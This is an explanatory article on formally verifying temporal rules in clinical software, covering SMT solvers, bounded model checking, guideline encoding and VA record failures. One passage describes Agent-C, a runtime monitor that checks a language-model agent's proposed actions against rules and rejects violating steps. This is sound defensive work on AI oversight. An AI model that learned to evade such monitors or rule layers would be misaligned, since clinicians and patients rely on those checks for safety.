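# Formal verification of temporal behavioural rules in AI-assisted clinical software

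## What is verified, and the three answers a solver can give

Formal verification proves mathematically that software obeys a stated rule. Many of the important rules in clinical software are temporal, meaning that they concern the order, persistence or timing of events, so checking them requires looking at more than a single moment. For example, a documented need must stay open until someone resolves it, and a repeat blood test must follow within six hours. Such rules matter more as AI systems move from answering single questions to acting over a whole course of care.

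*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint by employees of Waymark, which provides free medical and social services to Medicaid patients, gives a small example of how these rules fail. A clinician records a patient's social need at an early visit. Several visits later, a faulty maintenance step closes the entry, although nothing has happened to resolve the need. Every screen looks correct because open and closed are both normal states for a need, but the change from one to the other is wrong. The rule set is synthetic and belongs to a benchmark called CIV-Bench. Testing with a thousand random sequences of events did not expose the error.

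Record systems without AI have failed real patients in much the same way. From October 2020 to June 2021, a new electronic record at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for care, according to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general. The software accepted clinicians' signatures and the orders looked complete, but they went to a queue that staff did not know about. Clinical reviewers counted 149 adverse events and classed two as major. In one of these, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never received the psychiatric follow-up a clinician had ordered, and later contacted a crisis line in acute danger.

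VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes a patient who missed a mental health appointment in 2022. The record correctly marked the appointment as a "no-show", but the software did not pass it to the queue that prompts schedulers to call again, and staff never made the required three calls on separate days. The patient died of an accidental overdose some weeks later, and the inspectors concluded that the lack of contact may have contributed. The VA's press secretary told Stars and Stripes (2024) that the VA has since fixed the routing fault, and Nextgov's *Issues with VA's new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reports that it has also dealt with a second fault, the unknown queue. A verifier could have caught either fault only if its model of the software included the routing step.

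### The learned model and the rules around it

Clinical software can use AI at several points. A trained model can compute a risk score from the patient's record, such as the chance that the patient will deteriorate overnight. A dosing network computes the next dose of a drug; the one in *Vancomycert* (2026) controls doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic with a narrow range between too little and too much. A language-model agent may search a record built up over years, reconcile coded data with free-text notes, and decide what to do next. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 such systems on 750 real patient cases, and every one committed to an answer more often than the evidence supported.

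Ordinary decision logic that a person can read usually sits between the learned model and the patient. This rule layer determines what the model's output is allowed to cause. The radiology agent in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) can propose a change to a record, but the proposal is checked against 11 fixed rules before anything happens. One rule blocks a claim that an examination or a phone call took place unless the record documents it. Another allows forwarding only to authorised recipients.

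Verification mostly aims at the rule layer because a solver can settle questions about it. For a common type of neural network, deciding whether any input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete in the worst case, which in practice means that the work can explode as the network grows, and *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* notes that exact methods do not reach the largest models. A finite set of rules over yes/no values, ordered categories and bounded whole numbers is far more tractable. (Vancomycert does carry its proof through the network, but that network is a dosing controller and not a language model.)

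The proof covers only what the rules do with the facts they receive. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) applies clinician-written rules to conversations with mental-health chatbots, and a language model extracts 15 of the 16 facts that the rules use. If the model overlooks a mention of self-harm, the rules will still work correctly, but on a wrong description of the conversation.

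### States, traces and properties

To prove anything about the rule layer, one first describes it as a mathematical object. A state is everything that the description records at one moment, such as "housing need open, nobody has resolved it, two visits since the first entry". A trace is one sequence of states and events that the software can go through. Suppose a follow-up tracker has a clean-up step, meant for duplicates, that closes any entry left unedited for three visits. One of its traces is this:

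| Visit | Event | Housing need | Has anyone resolved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinician records the need | open | no |
| 2 | Routine visit, no edit | open | no |
| 3 | Routine visit, no edit | open | no |
| 4 | Routine visit, then clean-up | closed | no |

A transition system describes all such traces. It consists of the possible states, the starting states (here, a patient with no recorded need) and a relation that specifies which states can follow each state. The clean-up step is part of that relation, and a reviewer who reads that step alone may see nothing wrong with it.

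The rule that the tracker breaks is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up in a finite trace. By the fourth row the software has dropped an open need, and no later event can undo that. Bäumler, Balser and colleagues (2006), in *Verification of Medical Guidelines by Model Checking*, give an example with a time limit, from a guideline for jaundice in newborns. In jaundice, the pigment bilirubin builds up in the blood. The level must fall within four to six hours of the start of intensive light therapy, or the therapy plan must abort. They found a trace in their formal model of the guideline in which the six hours passed, the level did not fall, and the plan carried on, because the condition for aborting was too weak.

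Other rules, called liveness properties, require that something eventually happens. The same study checked one for each treatment plan, requiring that the plan eventually end once selected. No finite trace can violate this rule, because the plan could still end at the next step, so a counterexample must be infinite, typically a loop through the same states. Adding a deadline turns such a rule into a safety property. For example, "someone eventually repeats the test" becomes "someone repeats the test within six hours", and a trace that reaches the seventh hour without a test violates it. The version with a deadline is usually more useful in a clinic, because a test done three years late would still satisfy the version without one.

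### Asking for a violation

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT* (Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos, 2019) checks published decision-support rules for satisfiability. One heart-failure rule applied to patients aged 18 or over with no earlier adverse reaction to ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. That condition is satisfiable because a 60-year-old who has had no such reaction meets it. Another rule required the patient to be at most 18 and at least 50. No patient can meet both requirements, so the rule could never fire.

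An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver worked this out. The theories are built-in rules for numbers, lists and other data types. Without the theory of whole numbers, the solver would treat "at most 18" and "at least 50" as unrelated statements that could both be true.

A solver looks for one case, while a safety rule has to hold in every case. Asking it for a patient whom the software treats correctly would therefore be nearly useless, since the answer would be worth about as much as one passed test. The way round this is to ask for a patient whom the software treats wrongly. If M(x) means that x is a possible input or trace of the modelled software and P(x) means that x obeys the rule, then

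"for every x, M(x) implies P(x)" is the same statement as "there is no x with M(x) and not P(x)".

The solver receives the second half, "M(x) and not P(x)", and looks for an x that makes it true. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* applies this to an American Academy of Pediatrics guideline on feverish infants aged 8 to 60 days, under which an infant with a high-risk inflammatory marker must not go home. The solver looks for an infant with such a marker whom the encoded rules discharge.

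Satisfiable then means that the solver has found a violation, and it returns the values that cause it. When the encoding left out the absolute neutrophil count, a white-cell count, the solver produced a case in which the rules sent home a 22-day-old with a count above 4,000 and otherwise normal markers. A person can replay this counterexample on the software to check whether the violation occurs there.

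Unsatisfiable means that no violation exists within the query. For the faithful encoding, the solver gave this answer over all 1,696 combinations of age and markers, which amounts to a proof. For temporal rules, a query that covers ten visits does not rule out a violation at the eleventh. Covering courses of care of any length requires a further argument, k-induction.

Unknown means that the solver has not decided whether there is a violation, perhaps because it ran out of time or because its methods do not settle formulas of that kind. While testing their own verifier, the Waymark researchers found that it had briefly reported a solver timeout as "holds". They fixed the error, but it is easy to make and dangerous, because it reports a rule as verified when it may be violated.

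A verifier is sound if it never reports that a rule holds when some trace of the model breaks it. It is complete if it always reaches a decision. An abstention is an explicit report that the verifier has not decided, and it does not count as a pass. A verifier can be sound without being complete. For clinical use, soundness is the property to insist on, because an abstention means an afternoon's work for someone, whereas a false "holds" can put faulty software into use. The Waymark verifier always decides for rules over a finite set of inputs, but it may abstain on transition systems.

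### Proof before deployment and checks during use

All of this can happen before the software is used with patients. A proof covers every trace of the model within its scope, including sequences that no patient has gone through. A runtime check examines one proposed action or one unfinished trace while the software is in use.

The same kind of solver can do both jobs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that keeps a list of everything a language-model agent has done. When the agent proposes its next step, Agent-C adds it to the list and uses a solver to check whether the longer list still obeys the rules. If it does not, Agent-C rejects the step and the agent must generate another. The tests used retail and airline tasks, with rules such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. A clinical equivalent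 would be reading the allergy record before prescribing.

A runtime check works on real data, so it can catch a fault that the model of the software left out. But it acts late. It can block a forbidden step, but it cannot carry out a required one, such as drawing a blood sample, and can at best raise an alarm before the deadline. It may also stop an agent mid-task because of a faulty rule that a proof would have exposed months earlier. Hospitals could base such checks on the clinical pathways they already have, which are written plans for a course of treatment. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) proposes turning these pathways into monitors for robots and wearable sensors, though someone must first translate each pathway into logic and ground its numbers in clinical guidelines and drug data.

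### From written guidelines to AI components

The field began in the early 2000s, when the EU-funded Protocure project translated written medical guidelines into temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) reports the results for two guidelines, on newborn jaundice and type 2 diabetes. Writing them down precisely was enough to expose 61 anomalies, most of them gaps. Three medical experts reviewed a selection and thought most of the jaundice problems were minor and about half of the diabetes ones very serious. The work took over a person-year, partly because a specialist had to steer the theorem prover by hand. Bäumler and colleagues instead used a model checker, a program that explores the states of a transition system automatically, and checked about 400 properties of the jaundice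 guideline in three and a half hours. Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel (2008), in *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools*, tried fully automatic provers on the diabetes guideline, and *Using model checking for critiquing based on clinical guidelines* (2009) applied model checking to the records of breast cancer patients. A decade later, Hekmatnejad and colleagues turned to rules that computers execute. They translated seven decision-support artifacts for the solver Z3, which took less than a fifth of a second on each, but they checked only the conditions of the rules and not the actions that followed. The latest work verifies AI components. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to test whether the diagnoses in an AI-written radiology report follow from the findings in the same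 report. *Vancomycert* also accounts for time, with a proof that covers the dosing network together with a model of how the patient's body handles the drug.

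## Choosing what to verify and writing the rule in logic

A solver's answer applies only to what the formula describes, so the first step is to decide what the formula should describe. To check that an antibiotic never builds up to a toxic level, a verifier could examine the written requirements, the rules that cap each dose, or the network that proposes the doses. All three checks could pass and a patient could still receive too much of the drug.

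### What the proof is about

Checking written requirements can expose gaps before anyone writes code. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking*, give the example of a centre that holds health data. By law, nobody should access information that is inaccurate or out of date. The centre's own requirements limit when staff may access and update an item, and the solver looked for a trace that met all of them and still broke the law. It found one, because staff could collect the same item a second time and the time limit on updates did not apply to collection. Adding a ban on repeat collection made the requirements guarantee the legal rule. Such a check establishes nothing about the code written later.

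A proof about the rule layer covers the decision logic. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* includes guidance on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, which calls for urgent treatment when the systolic pressure is at least 160 or the diastolic at least 110. When the encoding used "and" instead of "or", the solver returned an example of a patient with only one severe reading whom the rules left untreated. The correct encoding passed for every combination of inputs. That result depends on correct input and on the encoding matching the software that a hospital runs.

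Tools that verify the learned model alone can rule out forbidden outputs, but *Vancomycert* points out that they consider only one pass through the network at a time. They also do not model what happens to a dose once it is in the body. Even if each dose is safe on its own, the network can still cause an overdose if each one arrives before the body has cleared the last.

To rule that out, the formula has to include a model of the patient. Vancomycert adds a standard simplified one, in which the body is a single volume that clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. This makes it possible to prove that no sequence of doses, however long, takes the concentration above the safe limit. The proof now covers only adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, and it assumes that doses are far enough apart for the concentration to peak after each one before the next is given. It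 also assumes a fixed clearance rate, so the equations no longer describe a patient whose kidneys fail during treatment.

For a language-model agent, developers can verify the list of actions it takes. In the Agent-C system of Kamath and colleagues, each entry records a call to a software tool, its inputs, its output and relevant facts from the database, so a rule that requires confirming a customer's identity can also require that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to that customer. An agent could satisfy a hospital rule that only requires reading the allergy record before prescribing, even if it then ignored the record, so a second rule must compare the drug with the allergies.

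### Operators for time

Ordinary logic describes a single state. Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other states of the same trace. Feng and colleagues use a version where every step has a time stamp, so operators can have time limits. In the table, A and B are statements such as "the need is open", and [a, b] is an optional time window.

| Operator | When it is true at the present step |
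|---|---|
| next A | A is true at the following step |
| A until[a, b] B | B is true at some step between a and b from now, and A is true at every step before that one |
| eventually[a, b] A | A is true at some step between a and b from now |
| always[a, b] A | A is true at every step between a and b from now |
| once[a, b] A | A was true at some step between a and b ago |
| A since[a, b] B | B was true at some step between a and b ago, and A has been true at every step after that one, including the present |

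An operator without a window covers the whole future or the whole past, including the present step. Many papers write "always" as G or □ and "eventually" as F or ◇. The arrow in "A → B" means that B must be true whenever A is.

**Persistence until resolved.** The obvious formula for a documented need is

always (need recorded → (need open until need resolved)).

This is slightly too strong. "Until" requires that the resolution happen at some point, so software that correctly kept an unmet need open for ever would break the rule. The usual repair is to allow a second possibility:

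always (need recorded → ((need open until need resolved) or always need open)).

One can also look backwards from the moment of closing, with "always (need closes → once need resolved)". That version has a trap. If a patient found housing two years ago and has since lost it, the old resolution satisfies "once", and the software may drop the new need. "Since" closes the gap:

always (need closes → (no new recording since need resolved)).

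*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* applies the persistence pattern to social needs, patients' stated treatment preferences, and maintenance therapy for opioid use disorder.

**Response within a deadline.** A repeat test within six hours becomes

always (abnormal result → eventually[0 h, 6 h] repeat test).

The window does not have to start at zero. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* describes a patient whose pressure should fall one to three hours after they take blood-pressure tablets. With the window [1 h, 3 h], a fall seen only in the first half hour does not satisfy the rule.

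**Required order.** "Read the allergy record before prescribing" becomes

always (prescribe → once allergy record read).

Without a variable for the patient, the formula would permit a prescription for one patient after reading another's record. It should instead say "for every patient p, prescribe(p) → once record read(p)". It probably also needs a time window on "once", or a record read three years ago would count. No procedure can decide satisfiability for every formula of a temporal logic with variables, so Feng and colleagues search for violations only up to a chosen number of data actions.

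**Never both together.** For two drugs that a patient must not combine, the formula is

always not (recommend drug A and recommend drug B).

A rule against recommending drugs A and B together catches only recommendations made at the same step. If drug A stays in the body for a week, the rule also needs "always (recommend drug B → not once[0, 7 days] drug A given)". If drug B lingers too, the rule needs the same condition with the drugs swapped.

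**Missing data must not lower urgency.** None of the operators above can express this, because they all describe a single trace and this rule compares two cases:

urgency(record with the value missing) ≥ urgency(same record with the value present).

The verifier in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* makes two copies of the inputs that are identical except that one lacks a value, then uses a solver to search for a pair in which the incomplete record receives the lower urgency. The paper summarises the rule as saying that missing data is not reassuring, but the formula is stricter. It must hold whatever the value would have been, so the software has to treat a missing value as the worst possible one. A busy clinic might prefer a weaker rule under which a missing value never counts as normal.

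The encoding must then represent "unknown" separately from "false". *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives every condition one of four values: supported, contradicted, both or unknown. Its example is a man with chest tightness, a sore calf and a recent 13-hour flight. After a normal first blood test for heart damage, the guideline on blood clots remains a candidate because the result contradicts none of its conditions.

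### Decisions that the English hides

Writing a rule as a formula forces choices that an ordinary sentence can leave open. The simplest is whether a time limit includes its endpoint. Feng and colleagues define a time interval as including its start and excluding its end, so a repeat test at exactly six hours would not count as "within six hours". In their example, staff may update an item only if "more than a week" has passed since the last update or collection. The formula requires that no update or collection took place between 1 and 168 hours earlier. The window starts at 1 because, if it started at 0, each update would count as a previous update to itself and the rule would forbid all updates. As a side effect, the rule allows two updates in the same hour.

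A temporal rule can measure time by the clock or by the number of steps. In *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, each step in a trace is an encounter, so a rule that covers "three visits" protects a patient for three weeks if they come weekly and for three years if they come yearly. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* uses a logic that cannot directly count events, such as five blood-pressure readings in 24 hours, so its proposed monitor keeps a separate counter. Whoever writes the rule must still decide whether the 24 hours are a calendar day or any period of that length.

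Clinical records also contain late entries. Suppose a repeat test is due by 14:00, a nurse draws the blood at 13:50 and the laboratory files the result at 14:20. Whether the software met the deadline depends on which of the two times the formula uses. Late entries also affect the order of the trace, because its time stamps may never run backwards. If a nurse records at 15:00 a dose given at 13:00, the model can place the dose at either time. A rule about drug levels in the body needs the dose at 13:00, although placing it there changes a part of the trace that a runtime check may already have passed. For a rule about the software's decisions, 15:00 is usually right, because the trace then shows what information the software had at each point.

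Exceptions are harder because no one can list them all. The patient may refuse the second test, move to another hospital or die. One can extend the formula to "eventually[0 h, 6 h] (repeat test or refusal or transfer or death)", but each addition gives the software another way to satisfy the rule without a test. If a faulty form sets "refused" by default, the proof will succeed even if the patient neither refused nor had the test.

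Structured English makes some of these choices visible. In FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, users fill in the parts of a fixed sentence, including the condition, the component responsible, the timing and the response, and the tool generates the temporal logic. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for 121 requirements of a mechanical lung ventilator, one of which forbids the system to resume ventilation after it has been off for 15 minutes. If users leave the timing empty, FRET inserts "eventually", so a requirement to sound an alarm would have no deadline.

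*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that began with 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress, all derived from a hazard analysis. Splitting some and merging equivalent ones left 117. About 70 per cent of these used "immediately" or "before", so most of the timing concerned instant reactions and order. "Timely" became "within 5 ticks" (steps of the model) in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another, while "high accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. Clarifying the wording took about ten hours of an expert's time over ten weeks. The numbers were estimates based on that expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory, and a proof of the finished formulas would be only as reliable as those estimates.

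### Auditing 64 requirements for a dialysis machine

A solver can check requirements for some defects before it verifies any software against them. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) built a system to do this, VERIMED, and tested it on 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. They fixed a list of 85 variables in advance, including yes/no states of the machine and quantities such as flow and pressure. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translated the requirements into formulas over these variables, and the solver Z3 checked the formulas.

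Most of the requirements have the form "if p, then q". Let C stand for background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative, and let M stand for C together with all 64 requirements. VERIMED then runs four audits:

| Audit | Formula given to the solver | Meaning of "unsatisfiable" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | The requirements contradict one another | Satisfiable |
| Vacuousness | C and p | The condition can never arise | None of the 39 conditional requirements is vacuous |
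| Violatability | C and p and not q | The background facts already prevent any violation | All 64 can be violated |
| Redundancy | M without this requirement, and p and not q | The other requirements already enforce this one | 2 of 64 are redundant |

For a requirement without a condition, the last two formulas use the negation of the whole requirement in place of "p and not q".

The two redundant requirements show why a person needs to review such a result. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure falls below its lower limit. Another requires the venous pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the second always holds, the alarm can never sound, so the solver correctly reports the alarm rule as unnecessary. But the alarm is there for when the pressure does fall. The encoding treats a goal for the machine as a fact, and an engineer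 who deleted the alarm rule as redundant would remove the safeguard.

VERIMED detects ambiguity by having the language model translate each requirement five times, independently, and comparing every pair of translations. For translations A and B, the solver looks for a state that A allows and B forbids, and then for the reverse. If it finds neither, the two translations mean the same. Otherwise it returns a state on which they disagree. This flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. Two of them limit the air in the blood line to 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for flows of "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min. The consistency audit would miss this problem even if both ranges included 200, because it checks only whether at least one state satisfies every requirement, and a state with any other flow rate could satisfy them.

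The language model then rewrote the flagged requirements with the help of these states until five new translations agreed, and it succeeded for all 12. The new wording assigns 200 mL/min to the lower range. Agreement does not guarantee that the meaning survived, however. One requirement originally had a pump deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume", and the rewritten version mentions only the set rate. All five translations now agree on a requirement that has lost one of its two options. Hall and Eiers pass the rewritten text to the user for review, and this example shows that the review is essential. The test can also miss an ambiguity if the model happens to choose the same reading five times. (The paper's count of readings for each requirement is puzzling as well, since it lists 14 for the anticoagulant pump and five translations should yield at most five.)

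In a further experiment, Hall and Eiers planted one fault at a time by rewriting each of the 64 requirements with a plausible error, such as a changed threshold or a wrong action. VERIMED detected 63. It missed a wrong value that was identical to the original when expressed in the 85 variables. All 64 faulty sets remained consistent, including one that required the machine to do the opposite of disconnecting the patient's blood filter and sounding an alarm when the dialysis fluid was too cold. Every detection came from comparing the faulty formula with the original. This comparison is good at detecting changes to a correct requirement, but it can't reveal a fault in the first draft because there is no correct original to compare with. In a separate test with 256 requirements, altered based on types of fault in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, VERIMED detected 249.

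Two more checks concerned the translation itself. VERIMED turned its formulas back into English and then into formulas again, and all 64 came out equivalent to where they started. For a second device, a pump with which patients control their own pain relief, 135 of 144 did so at once and the other nine after one round of repair. This shows that the formulas survive a trip through English. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that none of their measures directly tests whether a formula captures what the original author meant. (They also used the solver's counterexamples to correct a language model's answers about the dialysis machine.)

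The main limit for clinical rules is that VERIMED has no operators for time. One requirement has the blood pump stop after the machine has returned 400 mL of blood to the patient. The rewritten version adds that the pump "remains stopped", and then explains this as "meaning the blood pump is not running". As a formula over a single state, that is

returning blood and volume ≥ 400 mL → pump off.

If acknowledging an alarm reset the volume counter to zero, the pump could start again without any single state violating the formula. A temporal version such as "always (returning blood and volume ≥ 400 mL → always pump off)" would detect the restart, though it would need an exception for the next treatment. Hall and Eiers state this limit and name temporal logic as future work. Their encoding can directly express only one of the five patterns above, "never both together", and only for a single moment.

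### Rules that already exist in computable form

Some clinical rules need no translation from English because they are already written in a formal language. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, publishes a format for decision-support rules. In 2019, Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked seven artifacts in this format: four rules that respond to an event, two documentation templates and one set of admission orders. They tested whether a condition could ever be true, which is in effect VERIMED's vacuousness audit.

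Z3 could satisfy six of the seven rules. The seventh has age limits that no patient can meet. Its code reads "≥ 18 PatientAge" and "≤ 50 PatientAge", which requires a patient to be at most 18 and at least 50. The author probably meant patients from 18 to 50 and put the terms in the wrong order, a mistake that is easy to overlook in a rule with 76 logical operators. Z3 identified the clause responsible by returning an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that contradict one another. The study also found that the HL7 standard had no way to specify a valid range for a variable. Age could be any whole number, so a solver could satisfy a condition with a patient aged 400 or minus 3, and a rule that no real patient could trigger would pass the check.

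The translator handled logic, arithmetic, comparisons and text completely, and lists and intervals in part. It "scarcely" supported time operators and could not count events. These limitations came more from the translator than from the clinical languages. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) compares four established clinical languages and finds that three support reasoning about time, including CQL, the language of the HL7 rules. The fourth, Arden Syntax, does so to a limited extent. A hospital could therefore write "repeat the test within six hours" in a standard language in 2019, but this verifier could barely check it.

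Progress since then has been uneven. Bouzinier and colleagues check whether a rule uses an appropriate kind of evidence, but their language, which they demonstrate on genetic variants, has no temporal reasoning. Fan and colleagues turn guideline text into conditions built from "all", "any" and "not". They record time only as a label on each fact, so their system can represent "recent flight" but not "open until resolved". The ward-robot proposal and *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* do include time, but the proposal is only a design and the paper's longitudinal rules are synthetic.

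### Translation by language models

Writing the formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) distinguishes three generations of translators from English to temporal logic. The first matched a sentence to one of a fixed set of patterns, much like the five above, and left the formula to be written later. The second trained smaller language models on pairs of sentences and formulas. The third uses large language models, which are now the most common approach and outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Kamath and colleagues also found that leading models could translate written policies into Agent-C's rule language.

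Clinical guidelines remain difficult to translate into logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) attributes failures of direct translation to timing that the text only implies, deeply nested conditions, and constraints that depend on context. Clinical guidelines have all three. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), which works with diagnostic guidelines from England's health-guidance body, notes that no automatic conversion method is widely used yet.

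It is also hard to measure whether a translation is correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields, including medical devices, and scores each translation by whether it is logically equivalent to a reference formula. A hospital formalising its own protocol has no reference formula, and the clinicians who know what the protocol means can rarely read temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain each formula by linking its parts to phrases in the original sentence. This can help a clinician notice a missing deadline, but if the model has misread the sentence, the explanation may repeat the misreading in fluent English. A safer test is to show the clinician a few short traces, such as a second blood test at exactly six hours or a need that closes after a refusal, and ask which ones the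 rule should allow.

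## Turning a rule over time into a satisfiability problem

A solver accepts only formulas, so the software must be translated into one too. For a decision within a single encounter, this is almost mechanical. The verifier in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* encodes each output of a rule set as a nested conditional: if the first rule applies, the output is that rule's value; otherwise, if the second applies, it is the second rule's value; and so on down to a default.

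One guideline that the Waymark researchers encoded concerns alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a stroke. Doctors must not give it when there is bleeding inside the skull or when the blood pressure is at or above 185/110. To test the verifier, the researchers also wrote a faulty version that left out the second number, the diastolic pressure. A simplified form of it looks like this in SMT-LIB (2026), the shared input language of SMT solvers, now at version 2.7:

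```
(declare-const systolic Int)
(declare-const diastolic Int)
(declare-const bleeding Bool)

(define-fun give-alteplase () Bool
  (ite bleeding false
  (ite (>= systolic 185) false
  true)))

(assert (and (<= 40 diastolic) (< diastolic systolic) (<= systolic 260)))
(assert (and give-alteplase
             (or bleeding (>= systolic 185) (>= diastolic 110))))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

Operators come before their arguments, and "ite" means if-then-else. The first assertion limits the inputs to plausible pressures. The second is the negated property that the rules give the drug although at least one contraindication is present. The solver returns "sat" and an example patient, such as one with a pressure of 150/115 and no bleeding. Adding a third condition for the diastolic pressure changes the result to "unsat". The range in the first assertion excludes impossible patients, like those the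 HL7 age rules allowed, but it must be chosen carefully because the faulty rules would pass if it stopped at 105.

The nesting order sets the rules' priority, which can matter as much as the rules themselves. One rule set in the same benchmark recommended an anti-inflammatory drug to a patient on anticoagulants. A safety guard had disabled the drug, but a higher-priority rule enabled it again.

The translation into SMT-LIB can introduce errors. The heart-failure rule that Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked requires that the patient's list of adverse reactions be empty. In their printed code, "the list contains something" becomes "there is an x equal to the first element of the list". That statement is always true, because every function in SMT-LIB returns some value for every input, even "first element" for an empty list. The rule requires the statement to be false, so the printed condition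 is unsatisfiable, although they report the rule as satisfiable. Their tool may have generated different code from the listing. The Waymark researchers guarded against such errors by going through all inputs of each decision rule set without a solver and comparing the results with the verifier's.

### Two copies of one patient

The rule that a missing value must not lower urgency compares two records, so its formula contains the decision logic twice. Suppose that a triage tool assigns urgency 3 for an oxygen saturation below 90 per cent, 2 for breathlessness and 1 otherwise:

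```
(define-fun urgency ((known Bool) (value Int) (breathless Bool)) Int
  (ite (and known (< value 90)) 3
  (ite breathless 2
  1)))

(declare-const oxygen Int)
(declare-const unseen Int)
(declare-const breathless Bool)
(assert (and (<= 50 oxygen) (<= oxygen 100)))
(assert (< (urgency false unseen breathless)
           (urgency true oxygen breathless)))
(check-sat)
```

The last assertion is true only for a patient whose urgency is lower without the reading than with it. The solver finds that a patient who has a saturation of 85 and is not breathless has urgency 3 with the reading and 1 without it. If the first condition becomes "(or (not known) (< value 90))", the solver returns "unsat". Everyone without a reading then gets the highest urgency, as the strict form of the rule requires.

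Both records share the variable for breathlessness, because they describe the same patient, but the record without a reading has its own number, "unseen", which can take any value. This helps expose a common bug, in which a rule uses the number without first checking whether it is known, so the result depends on whatever the database stores for a missing reading. The solver can set "unseen" to 100 and reveal the error. If both records used "oxygen", the incomplete record would still contain the true saturation, both urgencies would be equal, and the solver would wrongly find no violation.

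### Unrolling a course of care

Rules over time need more copies, one for each moment. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced this technique, bounded model checking, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999). Their later survey, *Bounded Model Checking* (2003), reports that most of the relevant companies, chip designers such as Intel among them, adopted it within three years. For traces with k events, the formula is

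Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each s stands for a full set of the model's variables, so s₀ holds their values at the start and s₃ their values after three events.

- **Init(s₀)** is true if s₀ is a permitted starting state.
- **T(s₀, s₁)** is true if one event can take the software from s₀ to s₁. The next link, T(s₁, s₂), uses the same s₁, so the links form a chain, and together with Init they describe exactly the traces with k events.
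- **Bad(s)** is true if state s breaks the rule. The last bracket requires at least one such state somewhere in the trace.

If the formula is satisfiable, the values of s₀ to sₖ are a trace that breaks the rule. If it is unsatisfiable, no trace with k events breaks the rule. This also covers shorter traces as long as every state has a successor, which the 2003 survey assumes. A model in which nothing can happen after discharge violates that assumption. With k = 10, the formula would exclude every patient who goes home after six events, so it would miss any violation in those six. Adding an event after discharge that leaves the state unchanged fixes this.

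For liveness properties, the survey adds a condition that the last state leads back to an earlier one, so that the finite list represents an endless trace.

Take a follow-up tracker like the earlier one, with a clean-up step for supposed duplicates, but let the step wait for four routine visits. Each visit has one event: the clinician documents a need, resolves it, or does neither. The state has three variables:

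- "open" is the status on the screen.
- "count" is the number of routine visits since the last edit.
- "owed" records whether a documented need still awaits resolution.

They start at false, 0 and false. In SMT-LIB, with a bound of five, the query is

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-datatypes ((Event 0)) (((document) (resolve) (routine))))
(declare-datatypes ((State 0))
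  (((st (open Bool) (count Int) (owed Bool)))))

(define-fun next ((s State) (e Event)) State
  (ite (= e document)  (st true 0 true)
  (ite (= e resolve)   (st false 0 false)
  (ite (not (open s))  s
  (ite (= (count s) 3) (st false 4 (owed s))    ; faulty clean-up
                       (st true (+ (count s) 1) (owed s)))))))

(define-fun bad ((s State)) Bool (and (owed s) (not (open s))))

(declare-const e1 Event) (declare-const e2 Event)
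(declare-const e3 Event) (declare-const e4 Event)
(declare-const e5 Event)
(declare-const s0 State) (declare-const s1 State)
(declare-const s2 State) (declare-const s3 State)
(declare-const s4 State) (declare-const s5 State)

(assert (= s0 (st false 0 false)))              ; Init
(assert (= s1 (next s0 e1)))                    ; T, five times
(assert (= s2 (next s1 e2)))
(assert (= s3 (next s2 e3)))
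(assert (= s4 (next s3 e4)))
(assert (= s5 (next s4 e5)))
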